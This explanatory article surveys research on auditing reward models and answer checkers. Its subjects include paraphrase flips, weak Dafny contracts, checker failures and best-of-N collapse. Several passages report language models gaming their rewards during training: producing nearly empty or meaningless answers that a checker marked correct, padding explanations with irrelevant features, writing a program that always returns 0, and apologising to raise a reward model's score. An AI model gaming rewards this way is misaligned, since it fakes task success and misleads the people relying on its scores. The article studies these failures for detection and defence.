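In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They compared rankings because some changes can reasonably affect a score. For example, putting an answer in quotation marks may make its style worse, but if both answers are quoted, the better one should still rank higher.

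| Kind of transformation | Examples | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| controlled | quotation marks around the text; extra spaces around punctuation; an irrelevant web address at the end | the meaning, by design |
| naturalistic | paraphrases by a language model; translation into Spanish and back; typing errors; one deleted word | the meaning, in most cases |
| specific to a subject | renamed variables in a program; a different format for the final answer in mathematics | what the program does, or the answer itself |

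In one illustration, the prompt asks for two species that live in the ocean. The better answer names a dolphin and a shark, while the worse one lists three animals. The paraphrase asks for two species that inhabit the sea and rewords both answers. A reward model would fail if it ranked the two-animal answer first in the original but the three-animal answer first in the paraphrase, and the original and paraphrased texts would be the witness.

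Wu and colleagues tested ten of the best reward models on RewardBench, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found substantial losses of accuracy across models and transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution presents its final answer in one format and every incorrect solution uses another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. At least 22 in every 100 pairs must therefore have changed order, and each of these is a witness. The model had apparently learned to recognise the format as well as the mathematics. Accuracy can stay the same even when some pairs flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

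In many cases accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A change that only made the text harder to understand should push accuracy towards 50%, so these changes must have pushed the reward models towards the worse answer. Accuracy usually fell further under the more adversarial transformations. One of these adds a comment calling the code bad to every line of the better program, and a comment calling the code good to every line of the worse program. The comments don't affect what either program does.

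Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the best one on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues did not tailor any transformation to a particular reward model, and they expect a targeted search to cause even larger losses.

### One flipped pair and the average

Wu and colleagues give a detailed example from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that was among the best on RewardBench. Its preference between two answers reverses when a few words of the input change, although the meaning stays the same. Because they name the exact version, anyone can download the model, score both answers before and after the change, and confirm the failure from the four scores.

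The Skywork pair is much more dramatic than the average result. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the usual way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 5 percentage points, so most pairs kept their order. They chose the Skywork pair to illustrate the problem, so only the average indicates how often such flips occur, and it covers only RewardBench's prompts and one language model's paraphrases.

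### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then used paraphrases to train a more robust reward model. A normal training method for scores reduces the squared difference between the reward model's output and the score s in the training data. They added a second penalty for scoring an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ differently:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

They set α to 10. The second term alone would be useless, since a reward model could make it zero by giving every answer the same score. The table compares the result with normal training.

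| RewardBench category | Normal training: original → transformed | With paraphrase penalty: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in every category, partly because the new reward model was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate on the original pairs. On the transformed pairs, it was more accurate in three categories but 2.2 points less accurate on safety, perhaps because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

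Surprisingly, the penalty often helped more with other transformations than with paraphrases. On difficult chat, the average loss from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. The new reward model also seems more useful in practice. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 64 answers or to select training data, a language model judge favoured the new one's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

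Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on both changes that should affect an answer's score and changes that should not. Their method, Crome, first asks a language model which qualities make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher, which is a kind of monotonicity.

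Crome teaches invariance by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and training the reward model to treat them as tied. A clearer answer is often longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Both answers are useless for an unrelated question, so the longer one should not score higher for its length. The developers therefore don't need to list in advance every superficial feature the model might reward.

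Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs that a normally trained reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. The wrongly ranked pairs are witnesses against that reward model, so the method resembles retraining on witnesses. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and safety accuracy by up to 13.2%, and it outperformed other methods on reWordBench. But the labels are only correct if the language model that wrote the pairs made the intended changes. If a rewrite meant to make an answer less factual leaves all the facts intact, the label is wrong.

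Rewording has exposed similar faults in process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, researchers trained a language model against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. Much of the gain therefore came from wording that the reward model scored more highly.

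### Errors of answer checkers

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming without a reward model. Instead, an answer checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the program on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the checker marks a wrong answer as correct, the problem, the reference answer and the wrong answer together form a witness against it. An auditor can rerun the checker to reproduce its decision, but also has to establish that the answer is wrong.

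Unlike paraphrases, some rules for answer checkers have an exact definition. The answers 1/2 and 0.5 are mathematically identical, so a checker that accepts one and rejects the other breaks an invariance rule. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that generated many rewrites of reference answers, all certified as mathematically identical to the originals. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted slightly wrong answers whenever the correct number was large.

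Tests for programs more often err by accepting incorrect programs. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker searched for incorrect repairs that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Each repair it found is a witness that shows test writers which behaviour their tests fail to cover.

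### A checker that failed after 450 steps

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied how such errors affect training. They first collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels closely matched those of human annotators. Three popular rule-based checkers accepted almost no wrong answers, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, often because of an unexpected format. The checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger language models.

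Huang and colleagues then added a small language model as a second checker, which looked only at answers that the rules had rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, the language model they were training averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

They then trained the second checker on labelled examples. On a test of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

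But this better-scoring checker was a worse source of reward. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o mark the new answers as well. The two rewards agreed closely for about 450 steps. The checker's reward then rose sharply above GPT-4o's, which fell steeply towards the end of training. The language model had learned to give answers with almost no content, or long stretches of meaningless text, and the checker marked them right. The language model's benchmark average peaked at 55.6%, and its performance eventually collapsed.

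Ordinary test answers rarely look like this, so the checker's accuracy on labelled examples did not reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore built an audit from 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless or misleading answers. The most effective kind fooled one checker 77.9% of the time. Training their own checker on labelled examples raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35%.

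Two checkers that output a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much more robust. They accepted at most 1.1% of wrong answers in each of six representative categories. When Huang and colleagues trained a language model against one of these checkers, the checker's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Some large general-purpose models that write out their reasoning were also fairly robust. Averaged across all the attacks, the success rate was only 1.2% against Qwen2.5-72B, but 12% against a version of the same size specialised for mathematics.

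The audit also found faults that training had not exposed. The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter checker accepted 23.6% of nearly empty answers, even though its reward had never diverged from GPT-4o's during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the language model being trained was too weak to find the fault.

A checker's error rate can also change with the strength of the language model whose answers it checks. One checker that Gupta and Joshi cite caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Adding judges may help less than expected, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading language models acting as judges provided about as much independent evidence as two.

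### What training records cannot reveal

Huang and colleagues needed GPT-4o's marks to confirm that the checker was failing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside information of this kind is generally necessary. Without other information about which answers are correct, a training record can't reveal whether the checker has accepted any wrong ones, even if the record contains every prompt, answer and mark, along with the language model's parameters and gradients.

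Suppose a language model gives two kinds of answers, A and B, and the checker accepts both. Both kinds might be correct, or only A might be. Training depends on the checker's marks, which are the same in either case, so both cases produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm based only on the record would therefore go off equally often whether or not the checker had made a mistake.

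Even if we knew that one kind was wrong, we couldn't tell which from the record, because it is the same whether only A or only B is correct. An automatic correction that makes A rarer would remove correct answers if A is correct and errors if B is. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer correct ones.

The proof allows any accepted answer to be correct, but someone who reads the record can often tell that a nearly empty answer doesn't solve the problem. That judgement is outside information because it comes from the reader's knowledge of mathematics, not the checker's marks. A sudden jump in reward can also be a reason to look more closely, but on its own it could equally mean the language model has learned something useful.

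To find a witness against the checker, an auditor has to determine whether some of the answers it accepted are actually correct. Moya and colleagues also use these audits during training. Their method makes the model less likely to give the wrong answers that auditors have found, and adjusts each update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising at the same speed.

The method was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the method audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and 95.2% were correct when it audited a random quarter of them.

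This task is unusually favourable to partial audits. Copying the hint always produces the same type of error, so correcting a few examples probably affects the others too. The theoretical guarantee, however, assumes that the audits cover every accepted wrong answer the language model might give.

### A task with an exact true reward

Even GPT-4o's marks contain mistakes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A language model must explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and determine which features were responsible for each decision. The true reward combines the share of cited features that were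 responsible with the share of responsible features that the explanation cited.

They then built faulty checkers. One gives full marks whenever the cited features are enough to determine the decision, even if the explanation also cites irrelevant ones. Suppose exactly three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites two of them and nothing else has a true reward of 0.8. One that cites all three plus five irrelevant features has a true reward of only 0.55, but this checker scores it higher. The two explanations are therefore a witness against the checker's ranking.

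Before training any language model, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each checker on pairs of prepared explanations. They measured its selection error, the probability that it scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half an error. This is essentially a violation rate, and the misranked pairs are witnesses. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against each checker. The model's true reward started at 0.731.

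| What the checker rewards | Selection error before training | True reward after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| the exact true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| citing the responsible features, with no penalty for others | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| the true reward, but with 15% of citations misread at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
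| the true reward, but without distinguishing some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In one run, the score from the checker that ignores irrelevant features reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, as the language model learned to cite more and more features. The checker that looked only at the decision gave every answer full marks because the language model already stated the decision correctly, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

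A language model used as the checker did no measurable harm in a single run. It had a selection error of 0.090 and tended to score explanations slightly too low. Checkers with the same selection error that scored explanations too high did more damage, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their frequency.

The size of the damage is less certain. Arunkumar and colleagues retested the checker that ignores irrelevant features in ten more runs, with different software and a second language model. The final true reward was always lower than with the exact checker, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original test. None of the explanations they tested showed why the drop was smaller. They trained no language model with more than 4 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

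### Valid proofs of weak specifications

In some programming languages, the answer checker can be a verifier that proves code correct. A Dafny programmer writes a contract that describes what the code must do, and Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used this check as the reward for training a language model with 7 billion parameters. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the language model had changed the contract or turned off verification.

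The average reward on 265 unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then inspected the answers to five tasks at successive points in training and found that some of the contracts were too weak. One task was a problem about packing cowbells, but its contract required only a non-negative result. The language model wrote a program that always returns 0. Dafny's proof was valid, but the program did not solve the problem.

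Other contracts revealed the solution. A task about the area of a farm included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the language model only had to call it. The resulting program is correct but takes very little skill to write. A high reward could therefore come from a wrong program, a trivial task or real progress.

Tan used another language model to score how well each contract matched its task, how much of the solution it revealed, and how hard the task was. Filtering on these scores reduced a larger collection of 2,334 tasks to 1,149. After training on the filtered tasks, with a chance to respond to Dafny's error messages, the language model's share of proved programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier reward of 0.581, which came from different tasks and included partial credit. The filter depends on a language model's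 judgement of what each task was meant to require, so some weak contracts probably remain.

Mathematical proofs have the same problem. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of the faults by mechanical proof.

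A verifier can also search for weak contracts directly, by looking for one input and two different outputs that both satisfy the contract. In the cowbell task, the outputs 0 and 1 both satisfy it for any permitted input. If a task has only one right answer, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong, so the pair proves that the contract is too weak even if nobody knows the right answer.

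## When does a valid witness reveal a fault that matters?

A learned objective may not need fixing even when a witness passes a replay. That depends on whether the property was the right one to require, how large the failure is, and whether the input will occur in use.

### Witnesses that an expert would dismiss

The usual robustness rule for image classifiers requires all images near a given one to get the same label, which assumes that a small change never alters what an image shows. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tested this assumption by inspecting the witnesses that the verifier α,β-CROWN returned. In one case, a handwritten 0 already looked a little like a 6, and the network labelled the altered version 6. This breaks the rule, but a person could reasonably read the altered image as a 6 too.

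The verifier found 695 witnesses for one digit classifier. On manual review, the new label was defensible in 79 of them, or 11.4%. (The paper's figure of 12.86% doesn't match its counts.) For a classifier of colour photographs, the new label was defensible in 35 of 615 witnesses, or 5.7%, so most of the witnesses for both classifiers were real errors.

Afzal and colleagues then loosened the property so that the network only had to give every nearby image an acceptable label, meaning one that at least three of nine other classifiers had chosen for the original digit. False alarms fell to 22 of 682 witnesses, or 3.2%, and the verifier proved the property for 307 images, up from 294. But a looser property can also hide real errors. The nine classifiers' votes marked 48 of the original 695 witnesses as false alarms, and 13 of those were real errors.

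False alarms are more common with text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three older language models, including GPT-4. Each test used a rule to compare a model's outputs on related inputs. Some rules required the same output after a paraphrase or a typing error, while others required a different output after a change such as an added negation. The models broke the rules in 18% of the tests. Cho and colleagues read 967 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults.

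Most of the false alarms came from transformations that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others came from how the test compared outputs. "Son" and "successor" both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the test counted the difference as a failure.

The 62% applies only to the reviewed sample. Cho and colleagues picked three violations for each combination of model, task and rule, so a rule that failed constantly counted the same as one that failed occasionally. Multiplying 18% by 62% would not give the models' true failure rate.

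Repeating a test doesn't show whether a fault is real either. Cho and colleagues reran the failing tests nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. The altered input is the same in every run, so it can consistently violate a rule that should never have applied to it.

### Reward changes that leave the best behaviour alone

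Checks on raw scores can raise another kind of false alarm, because two rewards with different values can favour exactly the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied agents that collect rewards over many steps. They asked which changes to the reward preserve the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Another is potential-based shaping, which adjusts the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

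R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a, and Φ assigns each state a number called a potential. The potential must be zero where the task ends but can be any number elsewhere. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot starts in room A. It can go straight to its charger for a reward of 0.5, or go through room B, which gives 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.5 and the detour is worth 0.9. The potential is 2 in room A, 5 in room B and 0 at the charger.

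| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to charger | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 2.5 |
| B to charger | 1 | −4 |

After shaping, the direct route is worth −1.5 and the detour is worth 2.5 − 0.9·4 = −1.1. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of room A, so the detour is still better. The potential of room B cancels out because the detour's first step adds it and its second step subtracts it.

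A check might require that reaching the charger never score lower than entering another room. The shaped reward breaks this rule because reaching the charger from B scores −4, while entering B scores 2.5. The witness is valid, but the shaping doesn't change the robot's best route. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *Value Alignment Verification* that a difference between two reward functions at some state does not necessarily imply misalignment.

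A reward model that scores whole answers has only one step, so shaping only adds a number that depends on the prompt alone. This can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. An auditor should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, since a difference between scores for different prompts may come only from that added number.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change may lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) details the limits of even the safe changes. Some training methods also reward an agent for keeping its choices random, and scaling the rewards then changes the result. For example, with equal weight on reward and randomness, an agent choosing once between rewards of 1 and 0 picks the better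 option 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises this to 88%.

A change in rewards can also be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, so the best policy is the same under both. If the second outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and 1.8, and the best policy may differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that such changes can give an action any average reward in a new environment where its outcome probabilities differ. An auditor who dismisses a witness as harmless should therefore recheck it before anyone uses the reward in a new environment.

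### Passing a test by ignoring the input

The opposite mistake is to trust a function because no witness exists. A reward that scores every answer 0 is monotone in quality and invariant to length, but it is useless because every policy is optimal under it.

A trained network can fail more subtly by ignoring a whole class of changes, including some that should affect its output. Dong and Qin (2026) studied this in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, using a task with exact answers. A network receives a set of points joined by weighted lines and must pick out the minimum spanning tree, the set of lines that connects all the points with the smallest total weight. A line is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest in some loop.

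If someone attaches new points through a single line, no new loop passes through the original points, so the original part of the tree cannot change. Attaching them through two lines does create such a loop. For example, if a line of weight 8 joins two original points and the new points connect the same two through lines of weight 1, 2 and 3, the line of weight 8 drops out of the tree.

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to give the same answer before and after single-line attachments. On graphs of 16 points with 16 more attached, seven variants of this training cut violations from 2.91% of pairs to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no change in accuracy. They then used two controls, which are changes that should alter the answer:

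| Change to the graph | Correct behaviour | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| attach points through one line | keep the original answer | 2.91% violations | 0.52–2.02% violations |
| attach points through two lines | change the answer | 97.6% respond | 66.0–79.0% respond |
| lower the weight of an original line | change the answer | 99.5% respond | 99.5–99.6% respond |

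The training had made the network less sensitive to attachments in general. The last control showed no sign of this because it attaches nothing. An auditor who used only that control would have concluded that invariance training had no downside.

The task doesn't require this trade-off. Dong and Qin split each graph into pieces that remain connected if any one point is removed, and ran the ordinarily trained network on each piece separately. This eliminated every violation they had observed, and the network still responded to 98.1% of the two-line attachments.

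The same principle should apply to reward models. If developers train one to ignore a language model's paraphrases, a good control would be a similar rewrite that changes one important fact, such as a date. Deleting half the answer would be a poor control, because a reward model that had learned to ignore small rewrites might still respond to such a large change.

### How large a failure has to be

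Exact rules are often too strict for trained networks. Wurm discusses the rule that an output must not depend at all on a secret part of the input. A network will break this rule if the secret is correlated with anything in the training data, but typically by a margin too small to matter. People usually want to rule out only an appreciable dependence.

A tolerance-based property allows differences up to a stated size δ. For invariance, it requires that

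|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every pair of inputs that differ only in the feature that should not matter. For monotonicity, it requires that raising the feature never lower the score by more than δ. The first toy reward is monotone in quality with a tolerance of 0.1 and invariant to length with a tolerance of 0.2. Both properties are still statements about all pairs of inputs, so by Wurm's results they are no harder to check, in the worst case, than the exact rules.

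Wurm proposes a different tolerance that compares two groups as a whole. Every output that one group can receive must lie within δ of some output that the other group can receive. This is probably harder to check, because the verifier must find a suitable partner for each input, and current verifiers can't handle it. It also guarantees less for individuals. Suppose a score equals q for one group and 3 − q for the other, with q between 0 and 3. Both groups can receive every score from 0 to 3, so the rule holds with δ = 0. But a person with q = 3 would score 3 in one group and 0 in the other.

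A tolerance on the score has to match the score's scale. Multiplying the toy reward by 1,000 leaves every ranking unchanged but raises its largest drop from 0.1 to 100. A user can avoid this by putting the tolerance on quality instead:

r(q, l) ≤ r(q′, l) whenever q′ ≥ q + κ

The score may then misrank two answers of the same length only if their qualities differ by less than κ. The first toy reward satisfies this rule with κ = 0.2. The user only needs to replace q ≤ q′ with q + 0.2 ≤ q′ in the query. For a credit score, κ could be a difference in salary that everyone agrees should count.

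Brown and colleagues apply the tolerance to behaviour. The agent's policy must achieve a true value within ε of the best possible from every starting state. This measures what people care about, but it requires knowing the true reward or having another way to judge the policy.

### A second toy reward

Whether an input will occur depends on how people use the score. A bank that scores whoever applies will meet faults about as often as they occur among its applicants. Training a language model to raise a score, though, changes which answers occur, and a second toy reward on the same square shows how much difference this can make:

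s(q, l) = q + 50·max(0, l − q − 2.9)

This reward equals the quality unless the length exceeds the quality by more than 2.9. Long, very poor answers then get a large bonus. The answer with quality 0 and length 3 scores 0 + 50·0.1 = 5, while the best answer of the same length scores 3.

The bonus, like the penalty in the first reward, applies in a triangle with two sides of length 0.1, but this triangle is in the corner with the lowest quality and greatest length. Inside it, the score falls by 49 per unit of quality. The slope in quality is again negative at 1 in 1,800 uniform points.

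The next table also includes a version of the first reward with its penalty multiplier raised from 2 to 50.

| Reward | Share of points with a negative slope | Largest drop when quality rises | Highest score | Quality of the highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first reward, r | 1 in 1,800 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| r with a multiplier of 50 | 1 in 1,800 | 4.9 | 3 | 3 |
| second reward, s | 1 in 1,800 | 4.9 | 5 | 0 |

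The last two rewards have the same violation rate and the same largest drop, but they carry very different risks when someone optimises them. The version of r scores its faulty region too low, so its best answers lie elsewhere, at quality 3 and any length up to 2.9. The second reward scores its faulty region too high, and the worst possible answer gets the highest score.

Changing how the tester draws pairs reveals only part of the difference. When the tester draws two random qualities and one random length shared by both answers, the violation rate is about 1 in 1,730 for s and 1 in 40,500 for r. Both rates look negligible. The second reward also ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly, so its score on an ordinary accuracy test would be excellent.

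### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

A simple way to optimise a score is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers are uniform points on the square, the average quality of the selected answer is:

| Number of answers N | Selected with r | Selected with s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
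| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

When s picks from N answers, quality improves until N is about 105 and then collapses. Only answers in one part of the faulty triangle score above 3, and that part covers 1/11,025 of the square. If a sample contains one of these answers, that answer beats every good one. A developer who tested s with samples of 10 or 100 answers would see almost nothing wrong.

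Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this effect for any score. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The selected answer has an average quality of

V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·uᴺ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1

The factor N·uᴺ⁻¹ puts more weight near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 answers, nearly half of the selections come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to the top share δ of scores can lower average quality by at most N·δ times the range of possible qualities, so it has little effect on the average until N approaches 1/δ. For s with 100 answers, this limit is 3·100/11,025, or about 0.03, which matches the small gap in the table.

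Training a language model against a reward can have the same effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The highest reward goes to an answer that the original model gives only 2% of the time, even though people would find it less acceptable. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The model gives the rare answer more often as λ falls.

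The share of faulty answers can rise suddenly as λ falls. For the second toy reward, with uniform answers at the start, this formula puts about 0.1% of the trained model's answers in the faulty triangle at λ = 1, 9% at λ = 0.25 and more than 99.9% at λ = 0.1.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that failed in a similar way. It had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training produced more and more apologies, and training collapsed.

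It is less clear how common such failures are. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows as optimisation gets stronger, and a result that quality must first rise and then fall for a broad class of selection methods. Gui and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the scoring errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, generating more answers keeps improving the selected answers. But if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually reflect mostly error, and the selected answers are no better than average.

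In tests on 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in programming. But they had only 32 answers per prompt, so the tests could easily have missed a fault in the top 0.1% of scores. In another experiment, with 256 answers per problem, they gave one reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The share of correct selections peaked when the model chose from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256. They found no clear decline when they included the questions.

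For a small scoring function, a verifier can search for this kind of fault directly. The user adds a constraint to the monotonicity query that the worse answer must score above 3, the score of the best good answer. For r, a complete verifier would prove that no such pair exists. For s, it could return the answers (0, 3) and (3, 3), written as (quality, length), which score 5 and 3. For a reward model too large to verify, developers can generate many more answers than they plan to use and have people read the highest-scoring ones.
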